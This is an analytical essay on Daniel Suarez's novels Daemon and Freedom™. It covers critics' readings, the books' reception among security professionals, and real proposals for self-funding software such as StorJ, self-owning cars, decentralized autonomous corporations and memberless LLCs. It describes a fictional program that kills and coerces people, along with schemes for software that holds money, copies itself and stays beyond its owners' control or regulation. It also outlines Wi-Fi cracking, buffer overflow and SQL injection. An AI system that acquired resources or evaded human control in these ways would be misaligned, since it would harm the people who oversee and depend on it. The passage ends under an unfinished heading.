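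This argument supports the Darknet for as long as the Daemon needs people. The Daemon cannot grow food, mill parts or judge a harvest without its operatives, so millions of them could in principle halt it by stopping work. But machines do a growing share of its fighting. A fleet of laser-armed drones, directed by Merritt's avatar, saves Greeley from the private armies. If machines could also farm and mill, the operatives would have no more power over the Daemon than the peasants had over the knight.

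The opponents also have a peaceful side. A 2010 review on the blog Automatic Ballpoint quotes a speech to Sebeck on an imitation Main Street. According to a plaque in the ground, the street is private property and the owner can withdraw permission to walk there. "America is just another brand purchased for its goodwill value," the speaker says. Greeley's Main Street is meant as a contrast, but operatives can also lose their place on the Darknet, as Loki finds out.

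### John Robb's part in it

Many of these ideas resemble those of John Robb, an American writer on insurgency who wrote *Brave New War*. In a 2010 interview with Boing Boing, Robb said that small groups defeat states by organising as open-source programmers do, with many independent teams copying whatever works, and by attacking the few points in a network whose failure spreads. His favourite example was MEND, a movement in the Niger Delta whose attacks on pipelines took a million barrels of oil a day off the market in 2007. He also blamed MEND for the record oil price and much of the 2008 financial crisis, which greatly overstates the group's effect.

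Robb called a state hollow when it keeps its borders and bureaucracy but no longer controls or offers much. Other groups then take its place. His example was La Familia, a drug cartel in the Mexican state of Michoacán that provided security, basic services and jobs. He hoped people would build "resilient communities" before the gangs arrived, and advised them to produce everything possible locally and "virtualize everything else". Greeley does this. The Daemon also resembles the cartel, since it is an armed network that offers protection and work where the government has stopped doing so. It therefore combines the resilient community and the gang, which Robb treats as alternatives.

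How much of this came from Robb is uncertain. Carson noticed Robb's name among the advisers in the acknowledgements of *Daemon* and suspected that the likeness was no coincidence. But when Carson (2012) asked him about it in *John Robb Interview by Kevin Carson*, Robb replied, "Didn't know Daniel before Daemon." He said they had since become friends and talked a great deal. The acknowledgement and Robb's answer can both be true, because Suarez could have added the name before Dutton reissued the book in 2009.

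The dates leave more room for Robb to have influenced the sequel than the first book. Suarez told Techland that he had 1,135 pages of the whole story by early 2004, the year Robb was starting to write about the guerrillas in Iraq, but that he finished the second half much later. The slogan about local production is poor evidence of influence, since Carson dates it to the Icelandic volcano's eruption in spring 2010, a few months after *Freedom™* appeared. Automatic Ballpoint refers to "John Robb's holons", but the term "holon" comes from Koestler.

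Robb recognised his own ideas in the sequel. Bauwens (2009) forwarded Robb's notice of the book to a mailing list a month before the book's publication, under the title *a fictional account of the next American revolution*. Robb listed the book's themes, including resilient communities and hollow states, and called them "staples of global guerrilla thinking". He acknowledged that the mad genius was a plot device.

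### Whom the new economy serves

Critics have disagreed about whether the Daemon is on humanity's side. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Suarez, Daniel* describes a program that "begins to treat humans as disposable" in revenge on the species. That fits the murders in the first book but leaves out the farms and Sobol's stated motive. At the other extreme, Carson regards the killing as a diversion and the Daemon as a way to bring about a society meant to survive the collapse of capitalism. He lists the assassination of thousands of spammers among the "more gratifying" episodes, which is at odds with his opposition to state power.

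This economy can harm the people it leaves out. When the Daemon destroys a company that refuses its terms, the staff lose their jobs even though only the directors made the choice. Outsiders have no score, cannot see D-Space and cannot rate the operative who has just ruined them, as the man in the shop discovers. Palen concluded that the Darknet is "no different from any other social system", because the powerful still ignore the weak, and the hopeless join if there is something in it for them. He is right about anyone who stands in Loki's way, but too harsh about Greeley, where people without much money or skill at violence have work, food and a vote that counts.

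Fourmilab's *Books by Suarez, Daniel* suggests that the Daemon may be a new operating system for human society, less rigid and hierarchical than the old institutions, or may turn people into "peripherals in a vast computing grid". It does not choose between the two. The early Daemon fits the second description well, since strangers assemble a weapon without knowing what it is. In Greeley, people know what they are making and who will use it, so the first description fits.

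Giguère borrows the idea of hegemony from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who argued that a ruling class keeps power largely because everyone else accepts its view of the world. Giguère thinks people need something to push them to break that acceptance. His model is the daemon described by the Roman writer Apuleius, an inner counsellor that accompanies a person's thinking, and he calls this kind of push "daemonic agency". The only purpose of Suarez's program is to force people to decide what their own purpose is.

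Giguère contrasts this with Martin Heidegger's view that modern technology leads people to see everything, including nature, as stock waiting for use. He believes the Daemon breaks that habit. But for most of the first novel the Daemon treats people as exactly this kind of stock, searching databases for those who are clever, lonely or desperate and putting them to use. Giguère asks whether "motivating" people might mean seducing them into giving up their judgement, and answers with Loki's remark that the Darknet reflects its people. That doesn't settle the question, because the Darknet would reflect them just as well if they had been seduced.

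Barberi reads the novels as class struggle. He thinks Suarez blames unemployment and misery on the sale of technical knowledge to a small elite, not on technology itself. Barberi calls this argument Marxist in manner and Suarez a radical democrat. The second label fits better, because Suarez told Techland that he owns a corporation and objects only to "unanswerable concentrations of power", whether in government, business or religion. His later novel *Influx* won a prize for the best libertarian novel of the year, so he has libertarian admirers too. Barberi also quotes the critic Dietmar Dath, who found it politically dubious to make a hero of the lone outlaw who protects society. Dath was writing about *Kill Decision*, but Barberi thinks its hero closely resembles Sobol. The objection applies even more strongly to Sobol, who answers to nobody and so holds the kind of power Suarez says he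 opposes.

### Consent under threat

The case for the Darknet is that most of its members joined freely. The Daemon threatened companies and early recruits, but by the time of Greeley, a family joins because its neighbours are doing well, and when Philips refuses, the Daemon lets her go. Many real states also began in conquest, and people don't consider English elections void because of the Norman Conquest.

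The case against the Darknet's economy starts with its funding, because money taken from companies under threat helps to build its towns. John Locke argued in 1689 that a man who signs away his estate with a dagger at his throat gives the robber no right to it, and the companies are in the same position. Thomas Hobbes had argued that a promise made out of fear still binds. The Darknet's claim to the companies' money depends on Hobbes's view, yet it appeals to its own members as free people.

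Fossen's consent is harder to judge, because nobody threatened him but the economy around him was failing. Sobol's avatar claims that the collapse was coming anyway and would have killed billions of people without the Daemon. If that is true, the Daemon offered Fossen a way out. Otherwise, it helped cause the collapse and then set conditions for escaping it. Readers have only Sobol's word for it, and forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 2010 Robb told Boing Boing that middle-class life and government safety nets would be nearly gone in the developed world in less than a decade, but both still exist.

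Robb also supplied a useful test of whether people are free to refuse. In a proposal that Carson discusses in *The Desktop Regulatory State* (2016), he imagined economies run as software. People would join the one whose rules they liked, and if it became unfair they would leave and start another. The worst punishment would be expulsion, which Robb thought would be enough if cheating gained people little and membership was worth a lot. For example, if membership brings someone $5,000 a year and is valued at ten times that, they would be foolish to lose $50,000 by stealing $2,000. But someone who cared only about money would still come out ahead by taking $1 million from the Major to betray a town.

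Expulsion alone cannot protect a system worth stealing, so Sobol's needs a harsher penalty. Suarez described the Daemon to Rieger as a reputation system that "will kill you if you try to wreck" it. That threat may be necessary against the Major, but it also applies to honest operatives who want to change the system radically, because the difference between reforming it and wrecking it depends on who is judging. Votes might settle that in time, but Sobol wrote the rule before there were any voters.

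Unlike a gangster, Sobol offers at the end to give up his power, and Sebeck tells him that the Daemon should go on. Sebeck is a better judge than he first appears, because the Daemon took his career, his family and his good name, which gives him reason to say no, and he has already refused the Major's offer to restore his old life. But Sobol picked him, and Sebeck alone decides whether the Daemon should exist, even though millions of operatives vote on one another's work every day. People outside the Darknet, most of whom still think the Daemon is a hoax, don't know that this decision is being made.

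## How security professionals and technologists received the books, 2006 to 2014

*Daemon* found its readers among people who build and defend computer systems, long before *Freedom™* raised the question of who should run a society. Nearly all of them thought Suarez had the technical details right, but many doubted that the system as a whole could work, and he eventually had to answer them.

### A campaign aimed at bloggers

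Programmers recommended the self-published book to one another, as Suarez had planned. In Publishers Weekly's *The Power of the Web* (2008), he described a "viral campaign" that he and his wife had designed to reach influential bloggers and technology experts.

Leinad Zeraus himself sent one of the first emails in October 2006, before the book was on sale. It went to Wes Peters of *Dæmon News*, a site for users of the BSD family of operating systems. In *Book review*, Peters (2006) wrote that he found most techno-thrillers dull because they are built around a trivial point that the author takes for a big idea. He liked this one, and added a joke from it to the collection in his office's bug-tracking software.

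Rick Klau, the most energetic champion of *Daemon*, heard of it early in 2007, when a marketing person at a small Californian publisher emailed him. He worked at FeedBurner, a company that delivered blog updates to subscribers. The publisher consisted of Suarez and his wife, so she was probably the marketing person. Klau expected a so-so book and assumed the publisher had run out of better people to ask. In April, Klau (2007) compared finishing it to walking out of *The Matrix* on opening day. One of his readers promptly worked out the real name behind the author's pen name.

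Klau then set out to make Suarez famous. He recalled in *Daemon is about to be a bestseller* that he introduced Suarez to anyone he thought would like the book. Matt Cutts of Google recommended it to his own readers, and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark supplied a quote for the publicity. After Google bought FeedBurner in June 2007, Klau had several thousand new colleagues. Several dozen of them read *Daemon*, and one bought a copy for everybody in her department.

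A copy eventually reached Stewart Brand, who started recommending it too. Early in 2008 he emailed Joi Ito, an internet investor who later ran the MIT Media Lab, to ask whether Ito still played *World of Warcraft* and had read *Daemon*. In *DAEMON*, Ito (2008) explained why the book excited him. He had once been obsessed with MUDs, text-only forerunners of today's online games, in which players could build rooms and monsters themselves. He used to imagine being the game. The players would be his hands in the real world, teaching him about it, bringing in their friends and paying for the computers he ran on. If he became popular enough, some of them would copy him and change the copy. Ito gave up the dream when companies with closed software took over online games, and *Daemon* brought it back. The game he imagined survives because people are fond of it, which fits *Freedom™* better than *Daemon*.

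When *Wired* decided to write about the novel that spring, its reporter needed a copy the same day. According to Klau, no bookshop in the San Francisco area had one, so Suarez sent a courier to Klau's house. Some shops elsewhere evidently stocked it, since the reviewer for the games magazine *The Escapist* first saw the Zeraus edition on a shelf.

On the day Suarez signed with Dutton, Google was showing its staff *WarGames*, and Peter Schwartz and the screenwriter Walter Parkes were there to answer questions. Klau mentioned the deal to Schwartz and learned that both guests already admired the book. So a handful of well-connected people, several of whom knew each other, did much to make *Daemon* known. Their enthusiasm was real, but their opinions were not fully independent.

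Suarez kept up the campaign after he had a publisher. When Cutts reviewed the sequel in 2010, Suarez thanked him in the comments. Further down the page, a fan marvelled that the author seemed to notice the smallest mention of his books. The fan wrote that, for a few free copies and the postage, Suarez had gained a salesman who would promote him in the Baltics for nothing.

### Blurbs, and the man from the White House

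Suarez's website has about twenty publicity quotes under the heading *More praise for Daemon*, most of them from people in technology. Newmark calls the book a scary look at the dangers of relying on networks. Tom Leonard, the lead AI architect of the game *Half-Life 2*, praises it for putting real technologies in a terrible light. His opinion is worth more than most because his job was the same as Sobol's in the novel. John Robb, who had his own political reasons to like the story, advises people to buy everything Suarez writes.

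Only a few of the twenty worked in or near security. Donald Donzal, who edited The Ethical Hacker Network, a site for people who test defences by attacking them, found *Daemon* "no typical hacking story". Jim Rapoza of the trade magazine *eWeek* thought that defenders might one day face automated threats more sophisticated than viruses, and that the ideas in *Daemon* would then be nonfiction.

The blurbs are advertising and can leave out some of what their sources said. Peters had called the technology "plausible and predictable", but the blurb describes it only as plausible. He had also disagreed with Sobol's solution and doubted that Sobol's recruits would be any use, but the publicity omitted both reservations.

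The most prestigious endorsement on the jacket comes from William "Billy" O'Brien, whom the Long Now Foundation (2009) listed as Director of Cybersecurity and Communications Policy at the White House when it advertised a reading by Suarez. O'Brien called the book "the greatest techno-thriller" and a credible account of "autonomous, logic-based terrorism". He wrote that experts had long feared an internet doomsday and that the Daemon was arguably more terrifying.

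Klau's account is more modest. O'Brien, who had attended the same university, phoned him in the spring of 2008 to ask about working at Google and offered Klau's children a tour of the White House. Klau called back to thank him and mentioned a novel that someone in O'Brien's job ought to read. Penguin Random House still advertises the book with a line from *Entertainment Weekly*, "so frightening even the government has taken note". O'Brien is the only official named in Suarez's publicity, and a friend's recommendation is weak evidence that the government as a whole took notice. Later versions of O'Brien's blurb describe him as the former director.

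### What the security people praised

Paul Asadoorian, who founded the podcast Security Weekly, has worked as a penetration tester, breaking into companies' systems at their request and reporting how he did it. Asadoorian (2009), in *Book Review*, wrote that he had planned some light reading on holiday but did little else, which annoyed his wife. He contrasted the hacking in *Daemon* with the laughable hacking in films and listed techniques he recognised from work. One was the kernel-level rootkit, software that hides an intruder inside the core of the operating system, where it is hard for ordinary security programs to detect.

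He also thought Suarez was doing the podcast's job of warning ordinary people who assume nothing will happen to them. He predicted that after reading the book they would feel odd when an airline's automated system called about a delayed flight. On 31 August 2009 Security Weekly (2009) broadcast an interview with Suarez and introduced *Daemon* as one of the best books its hosts had ever read. Asadoorian raised no doubts about the plot.

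Rick Howard also admired the books. He first wrote about them at iDefense, a company that sold intelligence about online threats, and reworked the essay in February 2014 for his new employer, Palo Alto Networks. He was about to propose a Cybersecurity Canon at RSA, the industry's main annual conference. To qualify, a book had to be timeless, accurate about the profession, and important enough that a professional who hadn't read it had a gap in their education. Suarez's two novels were among his early candidates.

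Howard's main evidence was the break-in by which Gragg, the future Loki, passes Sobol's test. His *Book Review* goes through it tool by tool. Gragg uses a program called NetStumbler to find a wireless network, and a second program, AirJack, to make the router repeat the exchange in which a device proves that it knows the password. A third collects those exchanges. He takes the recording away and runs through a long list of likely passwords until one fits. (Howard expands the abbreviation PSK here as "phase-shift keying", a term from radio. In Wi-Fi security it means "pre-shared key", which is the password.)

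Once inside, Gragg scans the network for machines that answer. He uses a buffer overflow to take over the only Unix machine he can see, sending a program more data than it has set aside room for so that the surplus overwrites its instructions. He then gets into the well-protected web server behind that machine by SQL injection. He types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, and the server passes them to its database without checking them. Howard judged that all this could have worked in 2006 and that some variation would probably still work in 2014.

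Whether the password step would work depends heavily on the victim's choice of password. Suppose Gragg's laptop can test 100 passwords a second. It could try a list of a million common ones in less than three hours, but it would need nearly 900 years to try all of the roughly 2.8 trillion combinations of eight random letters and digits. Gragg succeeds because Sobol set the place up for a skilled intruder to get into. That makes it one of the most believable hacks in the book, but it does little to explain how the Daemon gets into thousands of companies that are trying to keep intruders out.

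Howard was also interested in D-Space as a place to plot. He noted that American intelligence agencies had considered whether terrorists might plan attacks inside online games, where players already talk about raids and targets. He could have strengthened the point by citing newspaper reports from two months earlier, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British spies had been operating inside *World of Warcraft* and *Second Life*.

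Frank Rieger was a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, the large German hackers' association, and chief technology officer of a secure communications company, according to *Frank Rieger*, a speaker's biography from the Berlin arts festival transmediale. He also wrote books about privacy and about machines replacing workers. In 2011 he interviewed Suarez for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and asked the most searching technical question Suarez received in these years.

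### The Long Now talk

Suarez presented the idea behind the novel as an argument about the real world in a talk at the Long Now Foundation in August 2008, between the contract with Dutton and the publication of the hardback. Much of the wording that people quote from the talk may not be his. Saffo (2008) posted the written summary, *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"*, on the foundation's blog and credited it to Peter Schwartz. Schwartz had found Suarez his publisher, and Saffo had supplied a blurb.

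Besides credit scores and number plates, the summary's examples include programs that answer directory enquiries and collect motorway tolls. People also encounter programs away from their computers, because cameras and phone-tracking sensors cover the streets. The summary forecast that bots would make up most of the internet's users by 2010. Whether that came true depends on whether one counts machines, accounts or traffic, which the forecast does not specify.

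The credit score illustrates only part of the argument. A scoring program applies a formula that people wrote, and a lender chooses the score below which it refuses to lend. Power therefore lies with the small group who understand the formula, which is the despotism Suarez warned of. But nobody has lost control of a credit score in the way that a company loses control of a bot when the only man with the password dies. In the talk, Suarez did not separate the danger that too few people control the machines from the danger that nobody does, and a remedy for one could make the other worse. Giving more people the password makes a lockout less likely, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse the bot.

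Jonathan Stray, a programmer who later became a journalist and then a researcher on recommendation algorithms, was struck by the loss of control. His post *Weak AI Will Win* mocked the usual story, in which superior minds spread through the galaxy's networks and debate whether biological life deserves to continue. The title makes a stronger claim than anything in the foundation's summary, where the bots are only winning "so far" and a new internet might still stop them.

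### Right in the parts, doubtful as a whole

The books delighted programmers partly because they expected little from fiction about computers. JR Peck, who gave *Daemon* ten out of ten on Slashdot in January 2009, opened his review with a notorious line from a television crime series, in which an investigator offers to write a program with windows and buttons to trace an internet address, something standard tools do with one typed command. After years of bracing himself for such mistakes, he found none in *Daemon*.

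Time went further the same month and called it "probably the most accurate novel about technology ever written". Its reviewer liked a scene in which Ross explains that he made a false government badge by photographing a man's badge through a zoom lens while the man ate lunch on a park bench, pasting in his own picture and printing it in his car. Cutts, in his *Book Review*, singled out the plan to recruit inside an online game, where the players tend to be younger than FBI agents and the government is unlikely to look.

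The toughest reader on details was John Walker, who wrote the Fourmilab website and had co-founded Autodesk, the company behind the design program AutoCAD. On the site, he reported one of the few mistakes he noticed. One of the Daemon's workers opens a file in AutoCAD on a Unix workstation, although AutoCAD had by then run only on Microsoft's systems for more than a decade.

Several of these admirers also thought the story could not happen. *Time* called the whole book "wildly implausible". Klau's first review had called it far-fetched, but "only in the aggregate", since each component was reasonable. This objection is more serious than it sounds, because small doubts about each part can add up to a large doubt about the whole. A plan with 200 steps that must all work, each with a 99 per cent chance, succeeds about 13 per cent of the time.

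Walker pointed out that no one could expect so many untried things to work the first time. Companies release an online game to the public only after testers have played it for months and designers have fixed the problems. Peck had worked with some extremely bright people, and none had built a system that could achieve such complex goals unattended. Howard could not believe that Sobol had foreseen every important response over three years and that his program then handled each one "without a glitch". He said his own web browser worked only if he restarted the computer regularly.

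Suarez's publicity did not distinguish between the individual technologies in the book and the system that combined them. According to the speaker's note for his talk at Microsoft Research, he declared that all the technology in the book was accurate and in current use. He was more careful when Rieger asked whether a system like the Daemon would need major breakthroughs in software design, and said that an incremental one would be enough. Both statements can be true, because every device in a system can be for sale even if nobody knows how to make them work together.

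### How good was Suarez's answer?

Rieger asked how one man could write and test all that software and model everything that might happen. The unwitting developers Suarez mentioned in his reply partly explain this. Most programmers in a large company see only a small part of the product, and a routine that searches news stories for a name looks innocent.

Somebody still has to join the pieces together, and secrecy makes that much harder. In an ordinary team, a programmer who doesn't understand what a component is for asks a colleague. Sobol's programmers must not find out what the components are for, so they have to bring every such question to him. If 100 developers each needed ten minutes of his time a day, he would spend nearly 17 hours a day answering them, while dying of a brain tumour. The Daemon then begins its campaign by killing two of the people who knew its code best, which protects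 the secret but also removes people who might have fixed a fault.

Suarez's second argument was that members improved the Daemon by adding tasks of their own. He is right about *Freedom™*, where millions of people can notice that something isn't working and change it. But Howard's complaint is about the earlier years, when the Daemon has few members, nobody has voted on anything, and it must get through a murder inquiry, an FBI siege, a secret task force and Sebeck's trial.

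A better defence from those years draws on game design, Sobol's own trade. If the Daemon's opponents could respond in three ways at each of ten moments, and every response led somewhere different, Sobol would have to prepare for 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. Game designers avoid this by writing stories that branch and then rejoin, so the next scene is the same whatever the player does. Sobol would then need only three replies at each moment, or 30 altogether. His ultimatum to companies works like this, because a firm that pays adds to the Daemon's income and a firm that refuses becomes a warning to others. The defence fails for the FBI and the courts, which have far more than two possible responses.

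Suarez conceded nearly every point about faults. He said the scenes of failure he had cut were "accurate", and insisted only that no single fault could bring the Daemon down, because it had no central core.

A program without a core can still fail everywhere at once if every copy contains the same mistake. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program with no core that copied itself across the internet. He was worried that administrators would fool it by pretending that a machine already had a copy, so he had it install itself one time in seven regardless. That was far too often. The copies piled up and slowed thousands of computers to a crawl within a day, before he could correct the rate.

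Criminals who ran large botnets in Suarez's day were alive to correct such mistakes. Conficker, which infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, went through five versions in about five months as its makers responded to the people fighting it. Sobol could similarly test some of his plan in his popular games, watching how thousands of players handled a riddle or a talking German officer before he relied on either, but he could not test how people would react to his death.

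The people the Daemon recruits may be as unreliable as its software. Peters raised this in 2006, before the other doubters. He argued that people become misfits because they won't take direction and are "too likely to act randomly to count on". He saw that Suarez meant the recruits as capable, misjudged outsiders, but he didn't believe they would redeem society. Howard's view that expert gamers know how to organise large teams answers this objection for someone like Gragg. It is a weaker answer for the early recruits who were simply violent or desperate, although criminal gangs employ many such people.

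How much these failures would matter depends on the job. The Daemon can fail against a hundred companies and still take money from the next thousand, so a faulty version could probably have made a great deal. But it gets only one attempt at framing Sebeck. A wrong date in one forged bank record might have cleared him, and the public would then have learned that the Daemon was real while it was still small enough to fight.

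## Programs that own money, 2011 to 2018

The Daemon collects money, but when Suarez wrote the novel, a program had no lawful way to keep it. Banks open accounts for people and organisations, so Sobol needed shell companies. Bitcoin, a digital currency that began running in January 2009, let a program hold money without a bank account.

Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's records. Each holds a copy of the same ledger, which lists every payment. Receiving money requires an address, which works like an account number. Spending it requires the matching private key, a long secret number that produces a valid signature for each payment. To stop people from spending the same coin twice, the network requires computers to do a large and otherwise useless calculation before they can add payments to the ledger. If two versions of the ledger disagree, the network accepts the one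 with more calculation behind it. Nobody checks who holds a key, so a program can keep one in a file and use it to hold and spend money without a bank account or an owner.

Jerry Brito, who later headed the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, used *Daemon* to explain this change in *The Coming Robotic World*, written for Reason in late 2013. He wrote that Sobol's program in effect owned itself, though only because it "improbably" controlled companies with access to his wealth. With Bitcoin, a program no longer needed companies to hold its money.

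Brito's example was a website whose author wants it to outlive him. A trust could pay the bills, but only while its human trustees kept their word. Brito proposed a program that watches the site, moves the files if a host fails, registers domain names and pays for everything in bitcoin. If hosting costs $10 a month and the domain name $12 a year, a legacy of $2,000 would last about 15 years. To keep the site up longer, the program must earn money, so Brito had it resell part of the storage it rents. He thought people could build this with the technology of the day, although the law "doesn't contemplate such a thing" as a program that nobody owns.

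Brito also expected the first famous programs of this kind to be criminal, like the Daemon. CryptoLocker, which was spreading as he wrote, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. People ran it, but Brito saw no reason why a program could not collect the ransoms and spend them on something just as nefarious. In mid-2014, police forces in several countries took over the network of infected computers that spread CryptoLocker. This suggests a weakness in his idea, because a human gang can respond to a takeover by inventing something new, but a simple program could not have continued.

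The idea of a self-funding program is older than Bitcoin and *Daemon*. In January 1998 the British cryptographer Adam Back described one to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. Back (1998), in *autonomous agents*, imagined a market in processing time, bandwidth and disk space, where programs would pay their own way and either send their profits home or use them to spread. He wanted them for services that would be hard to censor. He also asked whether anybody would let such a program run on their computer, since it could pay for machines and use them to break into others.

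### A file store that hires people

Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces the Bitcoin version of the idea to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz. Gregory Maxwell, one of Bitcoin's developers, expanded on it in the same discussion. Maxwell's *StorJ* (2011) describes a program that sells file storage and uses the income to keep itself running.

StorJ can sell file storage without any judgement. A customer sends enough bitcoin for 24 hours of storage and one download, then uploads a file. Each day of storage and each byte downloaded reduces the balance. When the balance falls below zero, StorJ stops the downloads, and if nobody tops it up, StorJ eventually deletes the file.

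StorJ rents its servers from hosting companies that accept bitcoin and let software place orders. When it has money to spare, it rents another server and starts a copy of itself there. Each copy sets its prices according to its own costs, so a copy on a cheap host attracts customers and one on an expensive host goes broke.

The program cannot tell an attractive web page from an ugly one, but it can pay a person to design a page through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small jobs. It then shows the new page to some visitors and the old one to the rest, and keeps whichever sells more storage. The Daemon also judges Gragg purely by results. The version on the Bitcoin Wiki also has a mediator, who holds the designer's pay until the results are in.

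Finding new hosting companies is harder, because each signs up customers in its own way, and Maxwell thought the AI of the time was too weak to work out how. StorJ would therefore buy the knowledge from people. It invites proposals for reproducing itself. Someone who knows a suitable host offers a script that installs a copy there and tells it how to survive, and also puts up the money to start it, "and then some". StorJ tests the new copy and begins sending it customers, at first relaying their traffic to observe how the copy behaves and later sending them there directly.

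The copy pays StorJ a share of its profits. If it stops paying, or customers complain, StorJ shuts it down and keeps the funds. If the copy does well, StorJ repays the investor with interest and gives the copy control of itself. An investor may also propose changes to the program. Maxwell suggested that StorJ could evolve as the successful changes spread, although he recognized that malicious code might appear harmless during the tests.

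### When cheating does not pay

Maxwell wrote that StorJ can't recognize a bad proposal, so its terms must make cheating unprofitable. He gave no figures, but an example with invented ones shows how a deposit does this. Suppose a copy costs $100 to start, and StorJ requires a $150 deposit, which it will repay with $15 interest once the copy has proved itself. A cheat proposes a host that he secretly owns, planning to steal the copy's money there. StorJ spends $100 of his deposit on rent, which goes back to him. If it catches him and shuts the copy down, he loses the other $50, so he profits only if he can steal more than $50 first. If the copy takes in $5 a day and StorJ checks on it every day, he will get far less than that, while an honest host would have received $165.

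The extra $50 is essential. With a deposit of exactly $100, the cheat would get everything back as rent and keep whatever he stole.

The deposit no longer protects the copy once StorJ has repaid it. The copy then controls itself but still runs on somebody else's computer. Suppose it has saved $400 towards making copies of its own, and the host earns $8 a month from hosting it. The host would need more than four years to earn what he could steal in a minute. Maxwell saw this danger when a copy moves to a new host, and suggested that the copy choose hosts with a long record and perhaps split its money among several.

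The Bitcoin Wiki's remedy is trusted computing, in which a tamper-resistant chip locks the private key so that only the unaltered program can use it and even the machine's owner cannot read it. But Mike Hearn, the Bitcoin developer who did most to popularise these programs, said in early 2014 that trusted computing had never worked well enough.

### The car that owns itself

Hearn, then an engineer at Google, gave the best-known example of the idea in a talk at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh in August 2013. He described a driverless taxi that collects fares at its own Bitcoin address and pays for its fuel and repairs. When it has saved enough, it buys another car, installs its own program in the new car and lends that car some money to start with. The second car also owns itself once it has paid off the loan.

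Suppose a car costs $30,000 and earns $15,000 a year after fuel and repairs. It can buy a second car after two years. If all earnings go to buying more cars, the fleet grows by about half each year, to roughly 50 cars after ten years. In practice growth would be slower, because cars wear out and a growing fleet would have to cut fares to find enough passengers. Lower fares suit the purpose, which is to give passengers the profit that a taxi company would have kept. Someone would still have to donate the $30,000 for the first car.

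### Code in place of managers

Enthusiasts began to call such programs decentralized autonomous corporations, or DACs. According to Hassan and De Filippi's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2021), the term circulated informally on Bitcoin forums and spread in 2013. They quote one of its promoters, Stan Larimer, on regulating DACs: "you don't want to regulate them, and happily you can't". Another promoter was Vitalik Buterin, a 19-year-old co-founder of *Bitcoin Magazine* who was about to start Ethereum.

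Buterin (2013), in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, observed that automation had replaced factory workers but not managers, and asked whether it could replace the managers and keep the workers. A company would write its mission into code, which would earn money, find its own hardware and pay people for the jobs it couldn't do.

The owner of the computer that runs this code could switch it off, or change it to send him all the money. Buterin therefore wanted to spread the code over a thousand computers, any 501 of which could act together. Requiring 501 signatures on every payment would not have worked, because Bitcoin's standard software rejected scripts longer than 10,000 bytes. At about 70 bytes each, 501 signatures take up about 35,000 bytes. The limit leaves room for 142 signatures, which is a majority of at most 283 computers.

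He preferred secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces so that a chosen quantity of them can restore it and any fewer reveal nothing about it. For example, if the secret is 5, the method can use a line that starts at height 5 and rises by 3 with each step. Three computers each receive one of its heights after one, two and three steps, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can work out the line and its starting height. One computer alone cannot, because a line from any starting height could pass through its single point. To require 501 computers, the method uses a curve that takes 501 points to determine.

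With a related technique, the computers can sign a payment using their pieces without putting the key together. The work grows with the cube of the number of computers, from 1,000 steps for ten to a billion for a thousand. Buterin thought a thousand computers was about the practical limit. Only the core of the company would run this way, and it would hire outside contractors for complex thinking.

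In *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2*, Buterin (2013) asked how such a company could learn facts. Its computers could vote, and it could pay only those that agreed with the majority. This should work for the temperature in Berlin, which few people have any reason to lie about. Voting fails when the voters profit from the answer. Suppose the system issues more bitcoins when their price is high and gives the new coins to the people who report the price. If the price is $114 and the system tolerates an error of a dollar, they will all say $115. Once that is accepted, they can all say $116. Sobol's Daemon takes its facts from news reports, which liars can also influence, as Sobol's own reporter does.

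Paying people raises a similar difficulty. A program can easily pay for the fastest machine because it can measure speed, but it needs people mainly for work it can't measure. Buterin's example was "discovering a new API", an online service that the program could use. Bitcoin doesn't have to measure this kind of work. People who own bitcoins gain when the price rises, so some of them do useful work without being assigned it. Buterin suggested that other decentralized companies could also issue shares, steer people roughly with money and let the community work out the details, although he doubted that many would attract as fervent a following as Bitcoin's. The operatives in *Freedom™* similarly have a stake in the Darknet and vote on one another's work.

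An attacker could also join such a company under thousands of false identities, perhaps using a botnet, and then empty its account. To guard against this, Buterin proposed that each computer put up, say, 100 bitcoins. An attacker would then need more than 100,000 bitcoins to outvote 1,000 honest computers.

He described the decentralized corporation as "software directing humans", something between software that works alone and software that people use as a tool. He did not expect it to rule like a heartless robot, because it would give people the jobs that needed the most freedom and creativity. That is true of a worker hired to find a new online service. But the easiest jobs for a program to hand out are those it can measure, and they leave workers the least freedom. The strangers who pass weapon parts to one another in *Daemon* are also working for software that directs humans.

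### A company with no members

Soon after Brito complained that the law made no room for ownerless programs, Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might allow them by accident. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University with a degree in computer science, based his argument on the limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets most of its rules.

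An LLC's operating agreement can say that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then resigns, leaving the company with no members. Under a model statute that several states had adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But this rule is not on the statute's list of provisions that an operating agreement may not override, so Bayern concluded that the founder could exclude the rule in the agreement. The company could then own property, sign contracts, open a bank account and hire a lawyer, as the program decided.

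His example was a program that runs a network of vending machines. It hires people to install and fill the machines, checks their work and pays them in bitcoin. It might charge less than its competitors because nobody takes a profit. He thought people might set up such a business for the technical challenge, or pool their money to fund one they would later use as customers.

If a program injures someone, Bayern wrote, a court might hold its designer liable for negligence, or might act against the program itself by seizing its private keys. Forming an LLC would not protect a designer from liability for his own negligence. Selfish developers therefore had little reason to form one, so Bayern suggested changing the law to give them an incentive. A state could also require the program to pay a yearly fee, accept court papers electronically and obey judgments.

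Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, doubted that the statutes allowed a company to remain without members permanently, but he accepted another of Bayern's methods. The founder creates two companies, puts the same program in control of both, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves. Each company still has one member, so the 90-day period never begins.

### LoPucki's warning

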